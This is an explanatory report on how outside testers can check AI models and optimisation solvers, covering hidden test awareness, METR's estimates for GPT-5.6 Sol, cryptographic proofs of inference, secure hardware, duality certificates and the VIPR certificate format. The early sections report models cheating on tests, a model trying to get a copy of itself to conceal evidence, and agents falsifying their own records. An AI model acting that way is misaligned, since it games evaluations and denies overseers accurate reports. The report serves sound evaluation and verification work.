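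A tester who reads a model's reasoning will miss cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't say so. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model, it found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness stated in the reasoning. In other research, Anthropic used a method that translates internal activity into text and found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how often a model recognises a test, so a tester can't simply correct the results for it.

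Anthropic has also suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising tests, and certain kinds of misbehaviour then became somewhat more common. Outside testers can't do this with black-box access, so Apollo's parity rule would normally require the company to offer them a way to do it.

### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

A model may also cheat on a test. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, to get a better result. In June 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

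METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures length by recording how long skilled people take on a range of tasks. The result depended mainly on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
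| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This may underestimate the model, which could perhaps have done some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, and gives a figure well beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

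METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. They all depend on how much of the cheating METR detected, and the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and would not make it possible to fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores OpenAI had shared, so its outside evaluation relied partly on the developer's own results. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

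The misbehaviour was easy to see and OpenAI had told METR about other incidents, which somewhat reassured METR that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the model might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later falsified some of their own records.

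### Proving which model answered

Cryptography can establish which model produced an answer. The company first commits to a model by publishing a short code calculated from the model's weights. Any change to the weights would change the code, so the company can't later pass off a different model as the same one. Anyone can recalculate the code if the weights are public, but if they are secret, outsiders have to trust that the code belongs to the model the company describes. The company has to commit to each model only once. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic's FlashProve system took about 39 minutes on one H100 chip to commit to a model with 400 billion parameters.

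A commitment doesn't link the model to any particular answer. To prove that the committed model produced a certain reply to a certain prompt, the company can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

Such a proof is possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the company claims that A × B = C for three such tables. A checker can pick a random column of numbers r, calculate A × (B × r) and compare it with C × r. If C is wrong, the two results will almost never match. Proof systems use more elaborate random checks of this kind and add encryption to keep A and B hidden.

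Researchers published three such systems in November 2026. Solberg's Sable leaves out the zero-knowledge part. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, the unit of text that language models process and generate.

| | FlashProve (Anthropic) | Sable (Solberg) | FlashProve-Next (Song) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters |
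| Time to make a proof | 71–93 times as long as the model takes to read the text | 41–50 times as long as running the model; 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 450 seconds |
| Size of the proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | About 8 MB |
| Does it hide the weights? | Yes | No | Designed to, but the mathematical argument is incomplete |
| What it checks | By default, one token of the reply | The whole reply | A random sample of the calculation |

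Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a similar overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one, and a home computer can check a FlashProve proof in 17 seconds. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, which is affordable for an audit but expensive to add to every conversation.

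A company could cut the cost by proving only a random sample of its replies, chosen after it has sent them. Even at 93 times the normal cost, proving one reply in a thousand would increase the computing bill by less than 10%. If the company had secretly used another model for 1% of requests, a thousand such checks would almost certainly reveal the switch.

A more awkward limitation than cost is that FlashProve and Sable require exact arithmetic. Their proofs therefore cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while companies normally run one that rounds as it goes. Solberg found that the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token only 86% of the time. For FlashProve, the versions differed at 7% of positions in one set of texts and 9% in another. The effect on usefulness may be smaller, since Solberg's whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models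 scored within two percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test. Even so, the proof applies to the model customers use only if the company serves them the whole-number version.

Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, also points out that FlashProve doesn't check the random choices a model makes between possible words, and that it accepts a reply the company has cut short as if it were complete. Sable checks both, but each proof reveals a little about the model's weights. After about 19,000 proofs, an outsider could reconstruct all of them, so Solberg recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

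Song's system checks the model that the company actually runs. To allow for rounding and keep the cost down, it examines a random sample of the calculation and tolerates some errors. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. The system would catch a provider that sends the whole request to a cheaper model, but not one that changes "approve" to "refuse" at the end of a long reply. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive.

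*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that also saves time by checking only part of the calculation. The method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a record of one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, while an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove the whole run.

### Secure hardware

Secure hardware slows the model much less. The model runs in a sealed-off part of a chip, and the chip signs a statement of what software it loaded. A tester can check the signature using the manufacturer's public key. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that running a model this way reduced the rate at which an H100 chip could process text by 4–8%. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of only 1–3% on newer B200 chips with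 well-configured software, but 30–40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, although their higher figure is unfavourable to it.

This method requires the tester to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song notes that a stolen signing key or a flaw in the chip's built-in software could make the statement worthless, and that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium chips. The software also has to be approved as trustworthy. In Anthropic's design for confidential computing, a keyserver handles this approval and releases the keys needed to read the protected data. If the company runs the keyserver, it is approving its own software. Anthropic says it is exploring ways for other parties to check the software and run independent keyservers.

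### Are they the right model and the right data?

A company may have several models, each with a valid commitment, and give the tester the safest one. To rule this out, the tester has to compare the tested model's commitment with that of the model customers use. Customers can supply that second commitment only if they receive proofs too. The commitment must also cover more than the weights, since filters and hidden instructions affect how a chatbot behaves. Song's system includes hidden instructions in the commitment, but leaves out separate models that a company might use to screen requests.

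*zkLLMPoT (2026)* describes zero-knowledge proofs about how a company trained a model, with experiments on models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, committing to the weights would take roughly half an hour, and the proof took 131 seconds for a 512-token sample. A proof that a company used certain training data doesn't show that the data were accurate. Similarly, a lender could supply records only from its city branches, commit to those records and prove every calculation made from them, and the auditor would still get the national gap wrong.

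These techniques also can't stop a model from behaving differently in a test than in ordinary use, because the weights are the same in both. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been just as far apart if OpenAI had supplied a proof with every answer.

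## Why can nobody recognise the best answer by looking at it?

An example with just three pupils shows why a tester with full access to a program may still be unable to tell whether its answer is the best possible.

### Three pupils, three schools

Schools A, B and C have one place each, and the city wants to make the pupils' total travel time as small as possible. The journeys take this many minutes:

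| | School A | School B | School C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil 1 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Pupil 2 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pupil 3 | 20 | 35 | 30 |

Pupil 1 can go to any of the three schools, pupil 2 to either of the other two, and pupil 3 to the one left over, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 feasible allocations.

| Pupil 1 | Pupil 2 | Pupil 3 | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10) | B (20) | C (30) | 60 |
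| B (15) | C (25) | A (20) | 60 |
| B (15) | A (20) | C (30) | 65 |
| A (10) | C (25) | B (35) | 70 |
| C (30) | B (20) | A (20) | 70 |
| C (30) | A (20) | B (35) | 85 |

Suppose a program returns the 65-minute allocation. It breaks no rule and sends nobody to the school farthest from home. Pupil 2 could not have a shorter journey, and pupil 1 travels only five minutes longer than the minimum. An official who saw only this allocation would have no reason to object. But if pupils 1 and 2 swapped schools, pupil 1 would save five minutes and pupil 2's journey would be no longer. One of the two allocations that tie for best looks worse than this one, because it sends pupil 2 to the farthest school.

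A tester can list six allocations, but with 30 pupils and 30 single places there are 30 × 29 × … × 1 allocations, or about 2.7 × 10³². A computer that compared a billion billion of them every second would need more than eight million years to get through them all.

The problem itself can still be short enough to read. In PHPSimplex's *Dantzig interview*, the mathematician George Dantzig gives the example of assigning 70 people to 70 jobs. The formulation has only 140 constraints and 4,900 yes-or-no decisions, but there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. Psychologists met the same difficulty when matching recruits to jobs, and Schrijver's *On the history of combinatorial optimization* recounts that Thorndike spoke about it to the American Psychological Association in 1949. *Mathematical view of assignment problem* (2018), by Yet Another Math Programming Consultant, includes an old anecdote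 about a mathematician who heard about the task and replied that there was no problem, because the number of permutations was finite and one had only to try them all.

### One answer against all the others

Feasibility is a statement about one answer. To check it for 30 pupils, a tester confirms that each pupil has one school and each school has one pupil, and never has to think about any other allocation. Optimality is a statement about every answer the program did not choose. If S is the set of feasible answers and f(x) is the total travel time of answer x, then x is optimal when x is in S and

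f(x) ≤ f(y) for every y in S.

Finding one y with a smaller total refutes the claim, but checking a million members of S without finding one does not confirm it if S has 10³² members.

Swapping two pupils at a time to see whether the total falls quickly exposes the 65-minute allocation, but this test can miss a better allocation in other cases. Suppose three pupils each live 20 minutes from their present school. Pupil 1 lives 10 minutes from pupil 2's school, pupil 2 lives 10 minutes from pupil 3's, and pupil 3 lives 10 minutes from pupil 1's. Every other journey takes 40 minutes. The present total is 60 minutes, and swapping any two pupils raises it to 70, because one journey becomes 10 minutes shorter and the other 20 minutes longer. If all three pupils move to the school 10 minutes away, the total falls to 30. A tester who tried only swaps would therefore pass an allocation with twice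 the necessary travel time.

### Short proofs

Complexity theory, the study of how much work it takes to solve problems, mostly deals with yes-or-no questions. *Operational Research* (2023), an overview of the field, explains how to turn an optimisation problem into such questions: choose a target v and ask whether any feasible answer has f(x) ≤ v. Someone who could answer these questions could find the best total by repeatedly halving the range of possible totals. If the total is a whole number between 0 and 1,000 minutes, ten questions are enough.

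A question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof, and to coNP if every "no" has one. A proof is short if a computer can check it in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer within such a time limit without being given a proof, so P lies inside both NP and coNP.

The question "Is there an allocation that takes less than 65 minutes?" is in NP, because a 60-minute allocation proves the "yes" and anyone can check it by adding three numbers. Calling an allocation optimal means answering "no" to the question "Is there a faster one?" For many hard problems, nobody knows a kind of short proof that always exists when the answer is "no". *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest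 round trip through a list of cities. It is quick to check that a trip visits every city and is shorter than a given length, but there is no easy way to prove that no other trip is shorter.

Bulut and Ralphs (2021), in *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, identify where the difficulty lies in integer programming, in which some or all of the decisions must be whole numbers and the objective and constraints are weighted sums. Deciding whether any answer is at least as good as a given target is NP-complete, which means that the problem is in NP and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Confirming that a given number is the best possible value requires showing that some answer achieves it and that none does better. An answer that achieves the value is itself a short proof of the first claim, but there is no similarly ready-made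 proof of the second.

This claim is about what is guaranteed for every instance. A particular instance may well have a short proof of optimality, and a solver can sometimes produce one.

### Easy problems and hard ones

Plain assignment, the problem of the three pupils, is an easy case. The mathematician Julia Robinson reported in 1949 that if an assignment is not optimal, some ring of people can lower the total by all moving at once, each to the next person's place, as the three pupils did. A computer can search for such a ring quickly, and if there is none, the assignment is optimal. *Duality Gap, Computational Complexity and NP Completeness* (2010) describes a wider family of problems with this advantage, in which both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs.

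Faster methods matter more than faster computers here. Schrijver describes a 1946 algorithm whose number of steps for n pupils grows in proportion to 2ⁿ × n² instead of n!. That is about a trillion steps for 30 pupils, which a modern computer can manage, but more than 10²⁴ for 70. In later methods, the number of steps grows roughly with n³, which is 343,000 for 70 pupils.

The easy case becomes NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP, if the city limits the total cost of the buses and that cost differs for each combination of pupil and school. Integer programming in general is also NP-hard, as are the travelling salesman problem and the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977) proved in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem* that, unless P = NP, repeated small improvements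 can end arbitrarily far from the shortest trip if each step is fast.

"Hard" describes the worst instances of a problem, and *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) points out that a particular instance need not be difficult. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that solvers for integer programs have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. Some problems that were out of reach a few decades ago can now be solved to proven optimality in seconds. A proof of optimality may therefore still be possible for an NP-hard problem, though nobody can promise one in advance.

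### What was still open in December 2026

AI systems settled many old questions about computation in the autumn of 2026, but not whether P equals NP. If the two were equal, every question whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly could also be answered quickly, and there would always be a short proof that an optimal answer is optimal. Most computer scientists believe they are not equal, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96% after OpenAI and Anthropic each proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture. Basu and Sabin also quote him as feeling that a proof is "not far". But Lance Fortnow, another specialist, wrote on 3 December in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*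 (2026) that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

Even a proof that P differs from NP would not settle whether every optimal answer has a short proof of optimality that testers could check. NP and coNP could still be the same, in which case such proofs would always exist but might be very hard to find. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a web page that tracks such problems, still listed work on NP and coNP as open on 5 December.

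Many researchers assumed that satisfiability, a standard hard problem about making a logical formula true, needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the formula. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this assumption, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The result has no practical use for a tester so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

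A tester also can't always ask for a nearly optimal answer instead. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture. For many optimisation problems, this makes it NP-hard to guarantee an approximation even slightly better than one standard technique gives, as Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

### Four questions called "validation"

People who say that they have validated an optimisation program may have answered any of four questions.

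| Question | What proves the answer is no | What proves the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer feasible? | One broken constraint | A check of every constraint |
| Is this answer optimal? | One better feasible answer | A proof that covers every other feasible answer |
| Does the algorithm succeed on every instance? | One instance where it fails | A proof about the algorithm and its code |
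| Does the formulation express what people wanted? | A consequence that they reject | No calculation can, so people have to judge |

An optimal answer does not show that the algorithm is sound. A simple program might go down the list of pupils and send each one to the nearest school with a free place. In the example, pupil 1 gets A, pupil 2 gets B and pupil 3 gets C, for a total of 60 minutes, which is optimal. If the same pupils are listed in the opposite order, pupil 3 gets A, pupil 2 gets B, and pupil 1 has to travel 30 minutes to C, for a total of 70. A tester who tried only the original list would have confirmed a correct answer from a faulty algorithm.

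Trying every instance is as impractical as listing every allocation. Even with just three pupils and three schools, if each journey takes a whole number of minutes from 1 to 60, there are 60⁹, or about 10¹⁶, possible tables of travel times.

Checking an answer against the formulation cannot show that the formulation is right. Mathematicians face a similar problem with Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that someone may mistranslate a theorem into Lean, so that the computer verifies a different theorem from the one intended. Likewise, a solver can prove that 60 minutes is the smallest possible total even though the parents cared about the longest single journey.

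### The same asymmetry in fairness tests

Some fairness claims, like claims of optimality, can be disproved by a single counterexample. Suppose a lender promises that its model never treats two applicants differently if they are identical in everything but sex. A tester can prove this false by finding one such pair where the model approves one applicant and refuses the other, though that pair does not show how often this happens. A tester who finds no counterexample has learned only about the pairs they tried.

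How much a tester can learn by trying pairs of applicants who differ only in sex depends on how many pairs there are. If the model uses 20 other yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are 2²⁰ pairs, about a million, and a tester with enough queries can try them all. With 60 facts there are more than 10¹⁸ pairs, and a million trials would cover less than one in a trillion. Random sampling can estimate a gap between two groups' approval rates, but it can't confirm that a promise holds for every pair.

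Vidal and Ferry describe how researchers can use a solver for such searches. The tester writes the model as a set of constraints, adds the condition that two applicants differ only in sex, and asks for a feasible answer in which the decisions differ. Any answer the solver finds is an unfairly treated pair. If the solver proves that no feasible answer exists, the promise holds for every possible applicant, which no number of separate queries could have shown for the larger model. But many of these problems are NP-hard, and the solver may not finish on a large model. The tester also needs white-box access to write the constraints. If a company allows only queries, the tester can still prove the model unfair, but can't prove it fair unless there are few enough possible applicants to try them all.

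## How can a solver prove that its answer is the best?

An allocation of 30 pupils has too many alternatives to compare one by one. For some problems, though, a short calculation can show that no alternative is better. A solver can record that calculation in a certificate, which lets someone else check that the answer is optimal without trusting the solver or knowing how it works.

### Six numbers that rule out every faster allocation

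In the example of three pupils and three schools, the smallest total travel time was 60 minutes. A tester can prove this without listing the six allocations. The tester gives pupils 1, 2 and 3 the numbers 10, 15 and 20, and gives schools A, B and C the numbers 0, 5 and 10. For each pupil and school, the tester adds the two numbers and compares the sum with that pupil's travel time to that school.

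| | School A (0) | School B (5) | School C (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil 1 (10) | 10 + 0 = 10 ≤ 10 | 10 + 5 = 15 ≤ 15 | 10 + 10 = 20 ≤ 30 |
| Pupil 2 (15) | 15 + 0 = 15 ≤ 20 | 15 + 5 = 20 ≤ 20 | 15 + 10 = 25 ≤ 25 |
| Pupil 3 (20) | 20 + 0 = 20 ≤ 20 | 20 + 5 = 25 ≤ 35 | 20 + 10 = 30 ≤ 30 |

In all nine cases, the sum is no greater than the travel time. Every allocation includes each pupil and each school exactly once, so its total travel time is at least 10 + 15 + 20 + 0 + 5 + 10 = 60 minutes. An allocation that takes 60 minutes is therefore optimal.

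The table also shows why the 65-minute allocation is not the best. An allocation takes exactly 60 minutes only if the sum equals the travel time for every pair it uses. The 65-minute allocation sends pupil 2 to school A, and that journey is five minutes longer than the pair's sum.

In general, let t(i, j) be the travel time from pupil i to school j, and choose numbers u(i) for the pupils and v(j) for the schools so that u(i) + v(j) ≤ t(i, j) for every pair. If an allocation sends each pupil i to school s(i), then

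sum of t(i, s(i)) ≥ sum of u(i) + sum of v(s(i)) = sum of all the u's and v's.

This result is called weak duality. Any numbers that pass the checks give a bound, a proven limit on how good an answer can be. Badly chosen numbers give a weak bound, but it is still true. If all six numbers were 0, for example, the bound would be only that the total is at least 0. The tester can therefore use the numbers without knowing or trusting their source. For 30 pupils, the tester would make 900 comparisons and add up 60 numbers, instead of comparing more than 10³² allocations.

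Weak duality applies to all of linear programming, which is like integer programming except that every decision may be a fraction. Each constraint is multiplied by a number, called its multiplier, and the results are added to give a bound. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2017) gives the example of minimising 2x + y when 5x − y ≥ 2 and 3x − 2y ≤ 1. Subtracting the second constraint from the first gives 2x + y ≥ 1, so no answer can have a value below 1. The answer x = 3/7, y = 1/7 has a value of exactly 1, so it is optimal. The certificate consists of that answer and the multipliers 1 and −1.

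If a linear program has an optimal answer, some multipliers give a bound equal to that answer's value. This result is called strong duality. If a linear program has no feasible answer, some multipliers combine the constraints into an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 1, which proves that no feasible answer exists.

### When the decisions must be whole numbers

Strong duality can fail when a decision has to be yes or no. Suppose a city has a budget of 14 and four possible projects, and it must fund each project fully or not at all.

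| Project | Value | Cost | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 11 | 7 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |

An official who chooses by value per unit of cost will fund projects 1 and 2, which together cost 12 and are worth 19. This leaves too little money for either of the others. Projects 2, 3 and 4 together cost exactly the budget of 14 and are worth 21, even though this choice leaves out project 1, which offers the best value for money.

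To find a bound, a solver can temporarily allow fractions of projects. The best choice is then to fund projects 1 and 2 and half of project 3, for a value of 8 + 11 + 3 = 22. Every whole-number answer is still allowed, so none can be worth more than 22. But no choice of multipliers can lower this bound to 21, because the answer with half a project is worth 22.

The solver can get a better bound by splitting the problem in two. The city either funds project 3 or does not.

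- Without project 3, the best choice with fractions is projects 1 and 2 and two-thirds of project 4, worth 8 + 11 + 2.67 = 21.67.
- With project 3, the city has 10 left. The best choice is project 1 and five-sevenths of project 2, for a total of 6 + 8 + 7.86 = 21.86.

All the projects have whole-number values, so a whole-number answer can't be worth more than 21 in either case. Projects 2, 3 and 4 are together worth 21, so they are optimal, and two small calculations have covered all 16 combinations.

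This method is called branch and bound. In a larger problem, the solver repeats it as follows:

1. Solve the current case with fractions allowed, to get a bound.
2. Discard the case if it has no feasible answer or if its bound is no better than the best whole-number answer found so far.
3. If the answer contains no fractions, record it as the new best and close the case.
4. Otherwise, choose a decision that came out as a fraction, split the case on it, and treat both halves in the same way.

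When no cases are left, the best recorded answer is optimal. Solvers also add cutting planes, extra constraints that exclude some fractional answers but no whole-number ones, to reduce the number of splits. In the worst case, each decision doubles the number of cases, so 30 projects could produce more than a billion.

### The optimality gap

A solver that runs out of time can still report its best answer and its best bound. The difference between them is the optimality gap, which solvers often report as a percentage of the answer. The gap is the most that the answer can fall short of the best, and the true shortfall may be much smaller. If the solver had stopped with the official's choice, worth 19, and the bound of 22, the gap would have been 3, or about 16%, although the choice was only 2 short of the best. If the solver had found the answer worth 21 but had not yet split the problem, the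 gap would have been 1 even though the answer was optimal.

Many solvers stop once the gap is small enough. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of SCIP, an open-source solver, in which a problem with non-linear constraints counted as solved once the gap fell to 0.01%. On a cost of £10 million, that would be £1,000. For a city planning its bus routes, such a gap is usually as good as a proof of optimality, provided that the bound is correct, which a certificate lets the city check.

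### What a certificate file contains

The 2017 paper by Cheung and colleagues introduced VIPR, a file format for certificates named after the paper's title. A VIPR file contains the problem with its exact numbers, the best answer found, the claim to prove and a list of derived statements. Each statement has one of five reasons:

- It is a weighted sum of earlier statements.
- It rounds an earlier statement, where only whole numbers are possible.
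- It is an assumption, such as "the city does not fund project 3".
- It follows from each of two opposite assumptions, one of which must be true.
- It is a limit set by a feasible answer that the file contains.

The proof about the four projects takes seven lines in this style. Let x₁ be 1 if the city funds project 1 and 0 if not, and define x₂, x₃ and x₄ in the same way for the other projects. The budget constraint is 5x₁ + 7x₂ + 4x₃ + 3x₄ ≤ 14.

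| Line | Statement | Reason | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₃ ≤ 0 | Assumption | Line 1 |
| 2 | Value ≤ 21⅔ | 4/3 × budget + 4/3 × (x₁ ≤ 1) + 5/3 × (x₂ ≤ 1) + 2/3 × line 1 | Line 1 |
| 3 | Value ≤ 21 | Round line 2 down | Line 1 |
| 4 | x₃ ≥ 1 | Assumption | Line 4 |
| 5 | Value ≤ 21 6/7 | 11/7 × budget + 1/7 × (x₁ ≤ 1) − 2/7 × line 4 − 5/7 × (x₄ ≥ 0) | Line 4 |
| 6 | Value ≤ 21 | Round line 5 down | Line 4 |
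| 7 | Value ≤ 21 | Lines 3 and 6, since line 1 or line 4 must be true | Nothing |

To check the file, a program first confirms that the answer obeys every constraint and has the claimed value. It then recalculates each line in order, using exact fractions. For line 2, the left side adds up to 8x₁ + 11x₂ + 6x₃ + 4x₄, the value of the chosen projects, and the right side adds up to 65/3, or 21⅔. The program also confirms that each line uses only earlier lines, and keeps track of the assumptions each line depends on. The last line must prove the claimed bound without any assumptions. A person could do all these checks by hand for a small file, and could write a new checker without knowing how solvers work.

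Cheung and colleagues tested the format on 107 instances, using a version of SCIP that calculates exactly. They limited each instance to one hour and a 10-gigabyte certificate. The times and sizes in the table are averages over the instances that SCIP solved both with and without writing a certificate.

| | Easy instances | Numerically difficult instances |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 57 | 50 |
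| Solved without a certificate | 54 | 23 |
| Solved with a certificate | 39 | 14 |
| Solving time without a certificate | 23.2 seconds | 22.9 seconds |
| Solving time with a certificate | 48.0 seconds | 40.7 seconds |
| Checking time | 11.5 seconds | 5.3 seconds |
| Size of certificate as written | 77 MB | 49 MB |
| Size after trimming and compression | 10 MB | 5 MB |

Checking a certificate was much faster than solving the problem, as it should be if certificates are to save testers work. Writing certificates roughly doubled the solving time, partly because the certificate-writing version couldn't use all of SCIP's methods for finding bounds. On the easy instances, writing took only about 7% of the time. The certificates for seventeen instances hit the 10-gigabyte limit, but much of what SCIP had written was unnecessary. One certificate shrank from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes because the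 first bound was already tight and SCIP had spent the rest of its time looking for an answer that matched it.

### Why solvers make mistakes

Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits of each number. A fraction such as 1/3 is therefore stored with a small error, and these errors can build up over millions of calculations. If the true bound for a case is exactly 22 but the solver calculates 21.9999999 and rounds it down to 21, it may discard a case that contains an answer worth 22.

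To avoid this, solvers ignore very small differences, but these tolerances can also cause mistakes. Suppose a power station can produce up to 1,000,000 units when it is on and nothing when it is off. The constraint output ≤ 1,000,000 × y expresses this, where y is 1 for on and 0 for off. If the solver accepts y = 0.000001 as zero, its answer can have the station producing one unit while it is off.

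Cheung and colleagues describe wrong results as rare, but solvers have returned some on problems from circuit design. Engineers may ask a solver to prove that such a problem has no feasible answer, which would mean that nothing can make the circuit misbehave. A wrong result could therefore leave a faulty chip undetected. *A Hybrid Branch-and-Bound Approach for Exact Rational Mixed-Integer Programming* (2013) also mentions auctions in which people bid for combinations of goods, where a wrong result can have serious legal and financial consequences.

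Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors but not bugs. A modern solver has hundreds of thousands of lines of code or more, and Hojny and colleagues consider it currently impossible to prove that a program as complex as SCIP is correct. A certificate guards against both rounding errors and bugs, because the checker repeats the reasoning without using the solver's code.

Exact arithmetic is also slow, since the fractions can grow very long. Exact solvers therefore use ordinary arithmetic where they can and round in the safe direction. In the projects example, a solver could round the bound of 21.857142… up to 21.86, because an upper bound that is slightly too high is still valid.

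SCIP 10.0, released in November 2025, was the first version to offer users an exact mode. Hojny and colleagues tested it on MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of instances, running each instance three times with a two-hour limit per run. The exact mode solved 161 runs and ordinary SCIP solved 342. On the runs that at least one version solved, the exact mode was about 11 times slower. It was only 2.6 times slower than ordinary SCIP restricted to the same techniques, so missing techniques caused much of the slowdown.

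This suggests that exact solving can become faster still. Borst, Eifler and Gleixner (2024), in *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis*, had already adapted two techniques to exact arithmetic. One uses the constraints to narrow the range of each decision, and the other learns new constraints from discarded cases. Together they cut solving time by 23% and let the solver finish 15 more of the 396 runs.

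### Forged certificates

The checker can also have faults. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, Wood, Zhou and colleagues (2023) wrote invalid certificates that viprchk, the original VIPR checker, accepted.

One of them concerned the problem of maximising x₁ + x₂ when each is 0 or 1, where the best total is 2. The forged certificate contained the answer x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, and cited that answer as proof that no total could exceed 1. An answer with a total of 1 shows only that the best total is at least 1, but viprchk accepted the certificate.

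In another forgery, x₁ and x₂ had to be whole numbers between 1/3 and 1/2, which is impossible. The certificate contained no answer and no derivation, yet viprchk printed "Successfully checked solution for feasibility". Wood and colleagues also found that viprchk relied on notes in the file about when it could delete each line from memory, so misleading notes could make it reject a correct proof.

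They think that an established solver is unlikely to write such files. This is reassuring for a company that wants to catch accidental errors in its own work, but less so for an outside tester, who may be checking a company that wants to pass. A certificate is supposed to work without the tester having to trust whoever produced it, but a checker that relies on solvers behaving normally still requires some of that trust.

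The original description of the format left some rules vague or unstated, which was part of the trouble. Wood and colleagues wrote a precise definition of a valid certificate and a method for turning any certificate into a logical formula that is true exactly when the certificate is valid. They proved the method correct using Why3, a program for checking proofs, with about 130 intermediate results. Their proof covers the method but not the 4,500 lines of code that carry it out.

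A checker can itself be formally verified, which means proving that it is correct. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* describes a family of such checkers, with proofs that extend down to the machine code the computer runs. One of them, cake_vipr, reads VIPR files. Users still have to trust the definitions of the problem and of how the checker reads a file, the mathematical model of the computer, and the theorem prover behind the proofs. That is far less to trust than an entire solver, and outsiders can inspect it.

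### Is it the right problem?

If a program makes a mistake when it writes the problem into the file, even a perfect checker may accept a certificate that is a valid proof about a different problem. Mistranslating a theorem into Lean carries the same risk.

Eifler, Gleixner and Pulaj (2018), in *Chvátal's Conjecture Holds for Ground Sets of Seven Elements*, had to deal with this risk in a mathematical proof. The conjecture, from 1974, is about collections of sets that also contain every subset of each of their members. According to the conjecture, no group of members in which every two overlap is larger than the largest group whose members all contain the same element. The researchers wrote the search for a counterexample as an integer program whose optimal value is zero exactly when no counterexample exists.

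They then wrote a separate input checker in Coq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The checker built its own version of the constraints and compared them with the ones in the certificate, which took less than five seconds. An outside tester with a city's rules and records could check the constraints for a school allocation in the same way. This would catch an error in copying the rules but not a fault in the rules themselves.

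The work on this conjecture also shows how much the size of a proof can vary.

| Case | Total solving time | Size of certificates | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven elements, simpler formulation | 67 minutes | 21 GB | 21 minutes |
| Seven elements, improved formulation | 2 minutes | 163 MB | 29 seconds |
| Eight elements, in 38 parts | 11.5 hours | 14 GB | 33 minutes |

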